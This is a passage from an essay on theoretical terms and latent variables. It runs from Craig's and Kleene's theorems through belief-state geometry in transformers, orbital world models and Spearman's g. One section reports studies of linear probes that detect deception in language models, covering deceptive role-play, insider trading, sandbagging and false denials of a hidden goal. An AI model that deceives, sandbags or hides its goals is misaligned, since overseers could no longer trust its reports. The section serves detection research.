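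The replacement also depends on the theory it replaces. To produce its axioms, someone has to derive theorems from *T*, including its theoretical terms, and then discard most of those theorems. Ketland lists this dependence and the replacement's complexity as standard objections. He quotes the philosopher Hartry Field, who called the method "bizarre trickery" and complained that it does nothing to explain phenomena by a small number of basic principles. Hempel's other main objection is that a scientist may lose inductive connections along with the theoretical terms.

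The philosopher Bas van Fraassen rejected Craig's method, even though he thinks that science should aim only to be right about what people can observe. His reason was that removing a theory's theoretical terms does not stop it from being about unobservable things. If "smaller than" is an observational term, the remaining vocabulary can still express the claim that some things are smaller than anything visible. He described the reduced theory as "a hobbled and hamstrung version" of the original theory's description of everything.

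Putnam objected to the purpose of replacing a theory with its observational consequences. The replacement would make sense if successful prediction were the only aim of science, but scientists also use words such as "virus", "radio star" and "elementary particle" because they want to talk about viruses, radio stars and elementary particles. This objection won't persuade someone who sees no point in talking about such things, but it shows what Craig's method leaves out. A medical researcher with only the replacement could predict who will fall ill, but could not state that a virus is the cause.

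Few philosophers have adopted the method, and Ketland thinks its importance is mainly pedagogical. But the theorem still supports the theoretician's dilemma's premise that observational laws can make all of a theory's deductive connections. The objections are about how much else is lost when theoretical terms are eliminated.

### Extra terms can make a theory finite

A second result in logic concerns adding terms instead of eliminating them. The standard theory of the whole numbers, Peano arithmetic, has infinitely many axioms, because its principle of induction supplies a separate axiom for each formula. According to Zach's *Finite Axiomatizability of Theories in the Predicate Calculus Using Additional Predicate Symbols*, Czesław Ryll-Nardzewski proved that no finite set of axioms in the same vocabulary has the same theorems. But Stephen Kleene had shown in 1952 that a finite set is enough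 if it can include some extra predicates. The new theory proves exactly the same sentences in the old vocabulary.

Kleene's method works for any theory whose theorems a machine can list, provided that a theory with the identity sign is true only of infinite collections of things. Craig and Vaught (1958) state this condition in *Finite Axiomatizability using additional predicates*. They also distinguish a semantic version of the result, which concerns whether the new predicates can be given an interpretation wherever the old theory is true. Zach reports that their paper strengthened Kleene's theorem. Hazen (2001) called Kleene's result "sort of a converse to Craig's Theorem". Kleene's method adds terms so that finitely many axioms are enough, whereas Craig's removes terms but requires infinitely many axioms.

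This is the best case for theoretical terms on grounds of economy, since they allow a finite list of axioms to replace an infinite one. But the proof, as Zach outlines it, does not show that these terms must stand for something in the subject the theory describes, because the extra predicates are about the theory's own sentences, which the logician codes as numbers. With finitely many axioms, the logician can set up a little arithmetic, specify when a coded sentence is true, and pick out the codes of the original axioms. One more axiom then states that all the original axioms are true.

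Even if the original theory were about learning in rats, the new predicates would be about numbers and sentences. They would allow the theory to be stated in finitely many axioms without standing for anything in a rat. A theoretical term can therefore be very useful for stating a theory briefly, and even indispensable for stating it finitely, without naming a hidden cause of what the theory describes.

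### Summing out a latent

Statisticians have a much simpler way to remove a theoretical term. In a latent-variable model, they add up the joint probability over all values of the latent:

p(x) = Σ p(z) p(x | z)

where the sum runs over the values of *z*. Take the earlier example of ability and exam answers, with two questions and only two kinds of student. Half the students are strong and get each question right with probability 0.8. The rest are weak and get each right with probability 0.4. Once we know which kind a student is, the two answers are independent. The chance that a student gets both right is then ½ × 0.64 + ½ × 0.16 = 0.4, and similar sums give the rest of the distribution:

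| First question | Second question | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.4 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.2 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.2 |

The table leaves out ability but still shows the connection between the answers. A student who gets the first question right has a two-in-three chance of getting the second right, and a student who gets the first wrong has an even chance. The table alone is enough to predict one answer from the other.

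The table doubles in length with each added question, so for 20 questions it has 2²⁰ rows, or about a million. The model with ability needs only 41 numbers, which are the proportion of strong students and each group's chance of success on each question.

The table also doesn't determine a unique latent variable. In *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, Cho (2024) warns that many different processes can produce the same distribution over the recorded variables, and that learning from those variables alone will never resolve the ambiguity. In the exam, for example, there might be only one kind of student. Each student gets the first question right with probability 0.6, and success raises the student's confidence, so the probability of getting the second question right is 2/3 after a right answer and 1/2 after a wrong one. This gives the same four probabilities without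 any hidden difference in ability.

The same trade-off is far more extreme in language models. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and is given at most ten at a time, there are about 50,000¹⁰, or 10⁴⁷, possible contexts. A lookup table of the model's outputs would need a row for each context, with a probability for every possible next token.

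Nobody could fill in the table by counting examples. Cho notes that a table made from a sample gives probability zero to anything missing from the sample, and gives no prediction after a context that never occurred. The only other way to fill it in would be to run the network on every context and write down the results. The table would then depend on the network just as a Craig replacement depends on the original theory.

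### A process with two hidden states

Long tables are inconvenient, and in some simple cases no table of recent observations is long enough. One example is the even process, which has two hidden states, A and B, and produces an endless string of zeros and ones. In state A, it emits 0 and stays in A with probability ½, or emits 1 and moves to B with probability ½. In state B, it always emits 1 and returns to A. The process gets its name because the number of ones between any two zeros is always even, as in 0110011110.

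Suppose an observer sees the string but not the states. After a 0, the process must be in A. Each 1 then moves it to the other state, so after a 0 followed by *k* ones,

P(next symbol is 1) = ½ if *k* is even, and 1 if *k* is odd

An observer who remembers only the last ten symbols will sometimes see nothing but ones. There may have been ten ones since the last 0, or eleven, and the observer can't tell which, even though the two cases require different predictions. An observer who remembers a hundred symbols has the same problem after a hundred ones. So no finite window is always enough, although a description with two hidden states gives the right prediction every time.

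The error shrinks as the window grows. A window of ten symbols is all ones one time in 32. The best prediction then gives the next symbol a ⅔ probability of being 1, when the true probability is either ½ or 1. A window of 20 symbols is all ones only one time in 1,024. But each extra symbol increases the number of possible windows by more than 60 per cent, and the table has to list them all. However large it gets, some of its predictions will still be wrong.

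The hidden state is not something over and above the observations, because once a 0 has occurred, the process is in state B exactly when there has been an odd number of ones since the last 0. This equivalence is as exact as the definition of specific gravity, and it defines the state using only symbols that the observer could have seen. Like Hempel's definition of a magnet, it uses only observational terms but sets no limit on how many past observations might matter.

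The example therefore supports a claim about economy, since someone who tracks only whether the number of ones is odd or even can do what no finite table can. The example doesn't settle whether "state B" refers to anything further. The term might refer to the position of a moving part if a machine produced the string, or only to a fact about what had been written so far if a clerk wrote it by following a rule about pairs of ones.

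An observer who starts in the middle of the string and has not yet seen a 0 can't know the state, but can still have a reasonable degree of belief in each. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the general rule for updating such beliefs. Let η be a row of numbers, the probability of each hidden state. For each symbol *x*, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table of the probabilities of emitting *x* and moving from one given state to another. After seeing *x*, the new belief is

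η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the bottom line is the sum of the numbers in the top line and the new probabilities add up to 1. For the even process, the tables are

T⁽⁰⁾ = [½ 0; 0 0]

T⁽¹⁾ = [0 ½; 1 0]

with A in the first row and column and B in the second. In the long run the process spends two-thirds of its time in A, so the observer starts with (⅔, ⅓). If the first symbol is 1, multiplying gives (⅓, ⅓), and dividing by the total gives (½, ½). A second 1 brings the belief back to (⅔, ⅓). It goes on alternating until the first 0 arrives, when it becomes (1, 0), and from then on the observer is always certain of the state.

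### What trained predictors encode

A network could in principle learn to predict the next symbol by memorising short contexts alone, or by computing something like the observer's belief. To test this, Shai and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on strings from processes whose hidden states they knew.

Their main example, called Mess3, has three hidden states and emits three possible tokens. Unlike the even process, it usually leaves an observer uncertain of the state, however long the string is. A belief assigns a probability to each state, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The point moves with each token, and the points it can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues worked out the correct belief for every context, then looked for a linear map,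 as in a linear probe, from the transformer's 64 activations near the output to the three probabilities.

The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when the researchers fitted the map to 20 per cent of the data and applied it to the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the contexts, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so fitting alone did not produce the fractal.

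This result is weaker evidence of a detour through hidden states than it looks. In Mess3, the correct next-token probabilities have much the same geometry as the beliefs, so a network that predicted the next token well would contain much of the pattern anyway. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process in which different beliefs often lead to the same next-token prediction. The process repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. An observer can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which differ only in what they imply about tokens after the next one.

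The researchers found these beliefs when they combined the activations from all layers, but not in the last layer alone. The distances between the mapped activations closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² of 0.31). So the transformer had kept distinctions that make no difference to the next token but matter for later ones, even though it was trained only to predict the next token.

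These experiments show that the networks encode beliefs about hidden states, not the states themselves. Every belief is a function of the tokens so far, and two histories that produce the same belief lead to the same predictions about all later tokens. One could therefore describe the same result without mentioning hidden states, by saying that the network summarises the information in past tokens that is relevant to predicting later ones.

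A later experiment makes it harder to identify that summary with the states of a particular hidden machine. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained networks on two processes that no machine with finitely many classical hidden states can generate. The first, the Bloch Walk, emits four kinds of token, and a single qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory, can generate it. No finite quantum system can generate the second, the Moon process, but it has a simple description in which the belief is a list of three numbers. These numbers follow the same updating rule as before, but they need not be probabilities.

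The networks were classical, and the training data were ordinary strings of tokens. "Quantum" describes the mathematics of the most compact model of the data. For a classical process with three states, the possible beliefs fill a triangle, and only its three corners are states of certainty. For the Bloch Walk, they lie in a disc, and every point on the rim is a separate state of certainty. A network can store a point in either shape equally easily because its activations vary more or less continuously.

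Riechers and colleagues found that the networks did store the compact model's beliefs. They used both transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward. After a linear map, the angles between the networks' activations matched those between the compact model's beliefs almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.99 for both processes. They also mapped the activations to the beliefs of a classical approximation that uses only the last three tokens, but this fitted much worse, with an R² between 0.42 and 0.56 for the Bloch Walk and 0.36 for the Moon process. Untrained networks did not show the compact geometry, and during training on the Bloch Walk it became clearer as the networks' predictions improved.

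The comparison rules out that these networks were only keeping a table of the last three tokens, but it doesn't rule out every classical approximation. As with any linear probe, the strong fit shows only that the information is present. Still, the same geometry appeared in networks of very different designs, which would be a strange coincidence if each had learned a different shortcut.

Trained predictors take something like Hempel's theoretical detour. They predict future tokens from past ones through a compact quantity that is not in the data, although nobody programmed them to. But this quantity need not represent the states that produced the data. A classical machine with infinitely many hidden states could generate the same Bloch Walk strings as a qubit, and a network trained on those strings would have no information about which one produced them.

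Even when the data do come from a machine with three states, the linear map doesn't identify those states. One can rewrite a belief about the three states in other coordinates, such as sums and differences of their probabilities, and adjust the updating rule to match. The predictions stay the same, and a linear map from the activations fits the new coordinates just as well. The corners of the triangle represent the three states because the researchers knew how they had made the data and labelled the corners accordingly.

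## Whether predicting new cases needs theoretical terms

Craig's theorem covers only the deductive connections that a theory makes among observations, but many scientific predictions are merely likely. Hempel used the example of white phosphorus to argue that a theory can support such predictions even when it has no observational consequences for Craig's method to preserve.

### The phosphorus example

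Hempel's miniature theory has two theoretical terms, "white phosphorus" and "has an ignition temperature of 30 °C". Five of its sentences give symptoms of white phosphorus: it smells of garlic, it dissolves in turpentine, in vegetable oils and in ether, and it burns the skin. A sixth links the other theoretical term to observation, since anything with that ignition temperature bursts into flame when the air around it is warmer than 30 °C. The seventh is the theory's only postulate, that white phosphorus has this ignition temperature. In symbols:

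Px ⊃ Gx,  Px ⊃ Tx,  Px ⊃ Vx,  Px ⊃ Ex,  Px ⊃ Sx

Ix ⊃ Fx

Px ⊃ Ix

Here P stands for white phosphorus, I for the ignition temperature, F for bursting into flame in warm air, and the other five letters for the symptoms.

All seven sentences have a theoretical term in their "if" part. An object must have the five symptoms to be white phosphorus, but other objects could have them too, so the symptoms don't imply that an object will burn. The theory has no observational consequences at all, apart from truths of logic. Suppose that the universe contained no white phosphorus and nothing else with that ignition temperature. All seven sentences would then be true whatever smelled of garlic and whatever burned, because their "if" parts would be false. The theory therefore rules out no pattern of observations. The Craig replacement keeps only the theory's observational theorems, which here are trivialities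 such as "what smells of garlic smells of garlic".

A chemist who finds all five symptoms in an object can still use the theory to make a prediction. The chemist infers that the object is probably white phosphorus, and the theory then implies that it has an ignition temperature of 30 °C and will burst into flame in warm air. This is an inductive systematization, like the prediction about Johnny's measles. The only inductive step is from the symptoms to phosphorus, and the Craig replacement cannot reproduce it because it contains no sentence linking the garlic odor to anything else. Hempel concluded that such a replacement cannot, in general, do everything the original theory does.

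### A gap in the argument

Philosophers argued about this conclusion for more than a decade. Israel Scheffler, Keith Lehrer, Raimo Tuomela and Ilkka Niiniluoto defended some version of it, while Clifford Hooker, Wolfgang Stegmüller and James Cornman opposed it. In 1972 Niiniluoto judged that Hempel's conclusion might well be right but that his argument for it was unsatisfactory. One difficulty with the argument is that inductive steps cannot always be chained together as deductive ones can.

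The chain can fail because evidence can support a hypothesis and still count against something the hypothesis implies. Suppose that 1 per cent of the chemical samples in a warehouse are white phosphorus, and another 10 per cent are a second substance that has all five symptoms but never burns. None of the remaining 89 per cent has all five symptoms, and a fifth of them burn in warm air. This is consistent with every sentence of Hempel's theory. Finding the five symptoms in a sample raises the chance that it is phosphorus from 1 to 9 per cent, but lowers the chance that it will burn from 19 to 9 per cent.

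The seven sentences are therefore not enough for the prediction. The chemist also has to assume that few other things have all five symptoms. Lehrer tried to rebuild the argument with explicit probabilities, but Niiniluoto thought the attempt failed. Niiniluoto himself held that theoretical terms can be logically indispensable for inductive connections of a different kind from the one Hempel described. He saw little hope of avoiding this result by extending Craig's method in the way Cornman had suggested.

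### The same prediction without phosphorus

Hempel's critics have a strong reply once someone writes down the probabilities. Suppose that 1 per cent of samples are white phosphorus, which always has all five symptoms and always burns in warm air. Among the other samples, the chance of having all five is 0.0001, the chance of burning in warm air is 0.05, and the two are independent.

In this numerical version of Hempel's inference, the chance that an unexamined sample will burn is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 6 per cent. The chance that it has the symptoms is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.010099. If it does have them, the chance that it is phosphorus is 0.01 / 0.010099, or 99 per cent, and the chance that it will burn is slightly higher.

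The theory also determines how often each combination of observations occurs. In 100 million samples, the expected numbers are:

| Five symptoms | Burns in warm air | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1,000,495 |
| Yes | No | 9,405 |
| No | Yes | 4,949,505 |
| No | No | 94,040,595 |

The table doesn't mention phosphorus. Of the 1,009,900 samples with the symptoms, 1,000,495 burn, which is again 99 per cent. The agreement does not depend on the numbers chosen. The probability of one observation given another is

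p(burns | symptoms) = p(burns and symptoms) / p(symptoms)

and both quantities on the right concern observations alone. Any theory that assigns them probabilities can be replaced, for this purpose, by the table it generates, just as the table of exam results replaced the model with ability in it.

Hempel's comparison was uneven. He let the chemist use background knowledge about how rarely the symptoms occur together elsewhere, but his Craig replacement contained no such knowledge. He recognised that it mattered, since he attributed part of the inference's strength to the independence of the five symptoms. But he meant only that each sometimes occurs in other things without all the rest, which is not enough for the inference. If each symptom occurs in about 16 per cent of other samples, and they are statistically independent there, all five occur together about once in 10,000. But if the symptoms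 nearly always came together, so that almost the same 16 per cent of samples had all five, finding them would raise the chance of burning only to about 11 per cent.

### Conditions nobody has sampled

The reply shows that a table can give the same predictions, but not how anyone would get the table. One way is to count past cases. Hempel, following Carnap, noted that some inductive predictions need neither a theory nor a law. If a chemist has seen many samples with the five symptoms, and every one burned in warm air, that record supports the prediction that the next will burn too, and the term "phosphorus" adds nothing to this prediction.

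The theory is more useful when conditions change. Suppose the chemist moves to a second warehouse, where only one sample in 10,000 is phosphorus and everything else is the same. The chemist has to change one number in the theory, from 0.01 to 0.0001. A sample with the symptoms now has a 50 per cent chance of being phosphorus and about a 53 per cent chance of burning. The chance of burning in the old table is still 99 per cent. All four rows of the table need to be changed, and someone who knew only the table would have no reason to expect them to change together.

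Or suppose somebody asks what will happen if a sample of phosphorus is warmed in pure nitrogen, which nobody has ever tried. The table has no row for nitrogen, so it can't be used to predict the result, but a chemist who thinks that phosphorus burns by combining with oxygen will predict no fire.

A critic can answer that the chemist's predictions for the second warehouse and for nitrogen can go into a bigger table that still doesn't mention phosphorus. This is correct, so the term is not logically indispensable even here. But the critic would be copying predictions that the chemist had made with the theory. The theoretical term's remaining role is practical. It identifies the part of the situation that stays the same when other parts change, so the chemist can use what was learned in one setting to predict what will happen in another.

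Researchers can test this role in trained models. A network trained to predict one kind of data might learn something like the table, or it might compute a quantity that is also useful elsewhere. Either method would work well on more data of the same kind, so researchers have to change the task or the conditions to find out which one the network uses.

### Orbits without Newton's law

Planetary motion is a good test because the quantity in question, gravitational force, is well understood. The size of the force between a planet and its sun is

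F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The force pulls the planet towards the sun. Kepler could predict orbits from their geometry, without this law, but Newton's law also applies to problems other than orbits.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each training sequence listed the positions of the planets and their sun at intervals of either a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained the network to predict the next position. Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

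They then tested whether the network would use Newtonian quantities to learn something new. They fine-tuned it, continuing its training on a small amount of data for a different task. In the first test, they made 100 small datasets in which the right answer was always a simple function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that organised orbits by these quantities should give similar answers for two orbits when the quantities are nearly the same. This network often gave different answers for very similar orbits, and similar answers for very different ones.

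The second test was about force. The researchers gave the network the true force vectors at 1 per cent of the points on orbits in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems. They then applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to its answers for five separate samples of solar systems. This produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass, and not on distance. For comparison, they trained another model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search recovered Newton's law from its answers every time.

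That comparison was partly unfair. The transformer had to work out the masses from positions recorded in bins about 0.014 astronomical units wide (one unit is roughly the distance from the Earth to the Sun). A planet's own mass has hardly any effect on its orbit, so some of the errors in the size of the force may be due to missing information. But missing information can't explain the poor predictions of the force's direction, because the force points towards the Sun, whose position was in the data.

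Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks. They found something similar in Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted a legal next move, but when the researchers fine-tuned a network to predict the whole board, it often got some discs wrong. The wrong board still allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one, so the network had apparently recovered little more of the position than it needed to predict the next move.

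These results fit the critics' side of the phosphorus dispute. A network can predict extremely well in the conditions it was trained on without a usable version of the quantity that physicists would make central to the explanation, and the lack of that quantity mattered only when the task changed.

However, the tests measure how a network learns, and they don't rule out that its activations contain information about force. Fine-tuning also changes the network it is meant to examine, and *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that this can corrupt the physics a model has already learned.

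### Getting the force back

Researchers soon found that the result depended on how the network was built. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, began with the 7,000 bins. The original network started with a random vector for each bin, so it had to learn from data that neighbouring bins are close together in space, and it learned this only roughly. The best linear map from the vectors back to the coordinates had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit plotted with that map looked like a fuzzy cloud. The network therefore lacked the accurate distances it needed to get the force right.

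They built a simpler version of the task, with one planet and a fixed sun, and gave new transformers the exact coordinates instead of bins. Small errors then built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away, so they added random noise to the past positions during training, which made the networks more robust. Finally, they varied how many past positions a network could use. Newtonian mechanics needs only two. For a short time step Δt,

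r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + (Δt)² a(t)

where r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends its path towards the sun.

When a network could use only the last two positions, linear probes recovered the force from its activations with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 past positions, the R² fell to about 0.9. The longer-context network instead encoded the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse, which probes recovered with an R² of about 0.998, but less accurately from the short-context network. The longer-context network also made better predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

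One should be careful with the result for two positions. Rearranging the equation gives the acceleration as a simple combination of the two inputs and the correct output:

a(t) ≈ [r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt)] / (Δt)²

So a linear probe might find the components of the force in any network that makes this prediction accurately and still carries its inputs. The probes also recovered the size of the force, which is harder to explain this way because it is not a linear function of the positions. But Liu and colleagues measured only what can be read from the activations, whereas the earlier study tested what a network could learn to do with them.

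In a second follow-up, *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) used a test closer to the original. They kept the bins and next-token prediction, but had the network predict how the planet moved relative to its star. They also trained it to predict how its own activations for a planet would change as the planet moved. They then fine-tuned the network on 25 force labels per orbit and tested it on 424 others.

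They scored each predicted direction by the cosine of its angle to the true force, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. The average was 0.34 for the plain network and 0.54 for the modified one. The modified network kept its advantage when the researchers changed the orbits without further fitting, scoring 0.51 against 0.31 on elongated orbits and 0.41 against 0.27 when they doubled the star's mass. It clearly improved on the plain network but did not recover Newton's law, since a cosine of 0.54 corresponds to an error of about 57 degrees. The force results also come from a single training run. Doubling the star's mass doesn't change the direction of the force at a given position, so that test could not show whether the network had learned how force depends on mass.

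Christou and colleagues also compared how well different versions predicted orbits. A version that computed the geometry between the bodies explicitly was the most accurate on ordinary orbits, but the version with the added objective did best on very elongated orbits and longer forecasts. Choosing between them by accuracy on familiar data would have meant using the less accurate version in the new conditions.

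The longer-context network's variables can still refer to something real, since an orbit has a length and width just as it has a force acting along it. In a blog post about the work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that several world models can predict equally well when the task is narrow, and that more varied tasks would separate them. Ellipses are enough for a planet circling one star but fail for chaotic motion, to which Newton's laws still apply. A variable that encodes the length of an ellipse would be useless for chaotic motion, but it could still refer to a real property of the orbits in the training data.

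### Probes for deception on unfamiliar data

The same problem arises when researchers train a probe on labelled examples to detect a feature such as deception, and want it to work on cases unlike those examples. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a linear probe on role-play scenarios in which the language model Llama 3.1 8B responded honestly or deceptively. They then tested the probe on three other datasets, two involving insider trading and one involving sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

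Their measure was the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive response a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so that guessing would give 0.5. For comparison, they trained other probes on part of each new dataset and tested them on the rest:

| Test data | Probe trained on role-play | Probe trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.87 | 0.95 |
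| Insider trading, report | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Sandbagging | 0.61 | 0.87 |

The activations contained the information needed to separate honest from deceptive responses in every dataset, but the direction learned from role-play often failed to capture it. To find out why, Yoo and Skapars split the role-play activations into the 100 directions along which they varied most. Using labelled examples from each new dataset, they picked 8 to 15 of these directions on average and retrained the probe on role-play with only those. Its score rose to about 0.93 on the insider-trading reports and 0.83 on sandbagging. The original probe had apparently relied on surface features of the role-play stories as well as something more general.

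So a probe can transfer badly even though the network contains what the researcher is looking for. The chemist's 99 per cent rule fails in the second warehouse for a similar reason. The second warehouse still contains phosphorus, and the word still refers to it, but the rule for recognising it depended on how common it was in the first warehouse.

A probe can also transfer well without tracking the property it is named after. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, suspected that probes for truth and lying might respond to other things that usually accompany truth. For example, chatbots learn in training both to be honest and to follow instructions, so their honest answers are often also obedient. The researchers made a dataset that separates honesty from obedience. In one case, the task is to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets.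 The correct answer, 13, appears in round brackets, while the wrong answer, 11, appears in square ones. A probe that responds to obedience will mark the wrong answer as true.

They made two more datasets on the same principle. In one, false answers are more probable than true ones, given the preceding text. In the other, the model plays a character who privately believes something false. All eight earlier probes they tested failed on at least one of the three datasets, but a new probe passed on all three. Its training data included elementary facts with answers that conflicted with instructions, so it could not succeed by tracking obedience.

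A probe that tracks obedience could transfer perfectly across any number of datasets in which the honest answers are also the obedient ones. It would still be wrong to call its direction "the truth feature", just as it would be wrong to call a unit that also responds to Hebrew "the Arabic feature". Exposing the error would require data in which truth and obedience conflict, and a single such dataset could be enough.

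Training on broader data can make probes transfer much better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 varied transcripts. Two models gave identical denials of a hidden goal, one true and one false, and one of the probes distinguished them with a score of 0.995. This is strong evidence that wording doesn't explain the result, since both denials used the same words. The probe could still be tracking either falsehood or something that accompanied it in both models, and researchers would need cases where one occurs without the other to tell which.

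## Intervening variables and hypothetical constructs

A probe's score is a sum calculated from a model's activations. A researcher who calls that score "the truth feature" makes a further claim, which can be wrong even if the sum is correct. In 1948 the psychologists Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl distinguished intervening variables, which only summarise relations among observations, from hypothetical constructs, which posit an entity or process beyond the observations that support them. By this distinction, the score is an intervening variable, and calling it the truth feature treats it as a hypothetical construct. Behaviourists could accept intervening variables without compromising their principles, but they had reason to be warier of hypothetical constructs.

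### Resistance and electrons

MacCorquodale and Meehl took two of their examples from electricity, and Roitblat (2024), in *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding*, applies them to AI. The resistance of a wire is the voltage across it divided by the current through it:

R = V / I

If 10 volts drive a current of 2 amps, the resistance is 5 ohms. Resistance is an intervening variable. The electron is a hypothetical construct because it is a particle that physicists posit to explain why currents behave as they do.

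One test is whether a description of observations can replace the term. A physicist can write "voltage divided by current" wherever "resistance" occurs, but no combination of meter readings means the same as "electron". Another test is whether the term implies anything beyond the observations. If the meters are right and the ratio is 5, the resistance must be 5 ohms. But every meter reading ever taken could be right even if there were no electrons, because something else might have moved the needles. MacCorquodale and Meehl called this extra content "surplus meaning".

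The tests also work in psychology. A gamble that pays £40 with a probability of one quarter has an expected value of £10, which follows by multiplication alone. Someone who says that a player finds the gamble attractive is positing something about the player that the multiplication doesn't establish.

Even resistance goes slightly beyond a summary of readings. Physicists speak of *the* resistance of a wire because the ratio of voltage to current stays about the same when the voltage changes, which is Ohm's law. Norman Campbell, a physicist whom Hempel quotes, held that gases have no electrical resistance because they don't obey that law. So a claim about a wire's resistance can turn out false at a voltage nobody has tried, but the mistake would be about voltages and currents, not about anything underlying them.

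Roitblat also concludes that resistance can't explain the voltage drop across a wire, because physicists define resistance by that drop. Collisions between electrons and the wire's atoms can explain it.

Scientists sometimes use the same term in different ways. Hull described habit strength as "merely a quantitative representation" of the after-effects of earlier training, which would make it an intervening variable. But when he used it to link past training to present response, he treated it as a hypothetical construct, and evidence that the equation fits is not enough to establish that such a construct exists.

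### Hempel's objection

On Hempel's account, reference can't distinguish hypothetical constructs from intervening variables, because every term of a true theory refers, whether or not it can be defined. "Resistance" refers just as "electron" does. Some writers had claimed that hypothetical constructs refer to something and intervening variables don't, but Hempel complained that they failed to explain what they meant by reference.

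Hempel was right about this. A wire has a ratio of voltage to current, and had one before anybody measured it. The distinction between intervening variables and hypothetical constructs marks how much someone is claiming. A physicist who reports only the ratio can be wrong about voltages and currents. If she adds that electrons collide with atoms, she can also be wrong about electrons. Because the difference lies in the claims, a single term such as "habit strength" can be used as either an intervening variable or a hypothetical construct.

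For the same reason, we need to ask what a latent variable refers to, as well as whether it refers to anything. A statistical summary may refer to a real property of the data, even though the person using it has a mechanism in mind.

### One cause or many small ones

The general factor of intelligence is a good example. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, proposed that a single factor, *g*, affects all of them. In his model, a person's score on test *i* is

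Xᵢ = λᵢ g + eᵢ

where λᵢ is how strongly the test depends on *g*, and eᵢ covers everything that affects only that test. If the scores and *g* all have a variance of 1, the correlation between two tests is

rᵢⱼ = λᵢ λⱼ

Suppose four tests depend on *g* with strengths of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The first two tests will correlate at 0.72 and the last two at 0.42, and the product of these correlations is 0.3024. Any other way of pairing the tests gives the same product. For example, the first and third correlate at 0.63 and the second and fourth at 0.48, and 0.63 × 0.48 is also 0.3024. Spearman took patterns of this kind as evidence for a single factor.

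Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed in 1916 that the pattern could arise without one. Suppose the mind has a very large number N of small, independent abilities, each with a variance of 1. Test *i* draws on a fraction pᵢ of them, chosen at random, and the score is their sum. The variance of the score is then N pᵢ, and two tests will have about N pᵢ pⱼ abilities in common. Their correlation is

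rᵢⱼ = N pᵢ pⱼ / √(N pᵢ × N pⱼ) = √pᵢ √pⱼ

This is Spearman's equation with √pᵢ in place of λᵢ. If the four tests draw on 81, 64, 49 and 36 per cent of the abilities, they will have the same correlations as before, even though no single ability has more than a tiny effect on any test.

It would be too quick to conclude that *g* refers to nothing if Thomson is right. Let T be the sum of all N abilities. Its correlation with test *i* is also √pᵢ, and the covariance that remains between two tests among people with the same T is

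N pᵢ pⱼ − (N pᵢ)(N pⱼ) / N = 0

The total can therefore replace *g* in the equations. People really have such totals, and the totals vary from person to person. Under Thomson's model, a psychologist who measures *g* is measuring something real, but it is a summary of many causes, not a common cause.

Test scores from a single sitting can't distinguish Spearman's model from Thomson's, but other evidence, such as the effects of a training programme, could. In Spearman's model, a programme can raise all the scores by acting through *g*, or raise one score by acting on whatever is specific to that test. It can raise two scores without changing the other two only if it happens to affect what is specific to each of those two tests. In Thomson's model, this will happen whenever the programme improves abilities that only those two tests use.

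### What realism about a latent variable commits one to

In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) distinguish two things that psychologists call a latent variable. One is the symbol in the equations. The other is a number, usually a weighted sum of a person's answers, that psychologists present as an estimate of intelligence or extraversion. Borsboom et al. remark that there is "nothing latent" about the weighted sum. To connect the sum to the symbol, a psychologist has to take a view on what the sum estimates.

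A model can fit the data well even if its latent variable doesn't refer to anything real. If people toss several coins each and a psychologist records heads as right answers, the results fit a standard model of ability and question difficulty perfectly, although nobody has an ability to toss heads. A good fit also doesn't establish whether a latent variable is continuous or categorical. A model with five continuous personality factors, such as the "Big Five" traits, implies the same averages, variances and covariances as a model with six types of people, so those statistics can't distinguish between the two.

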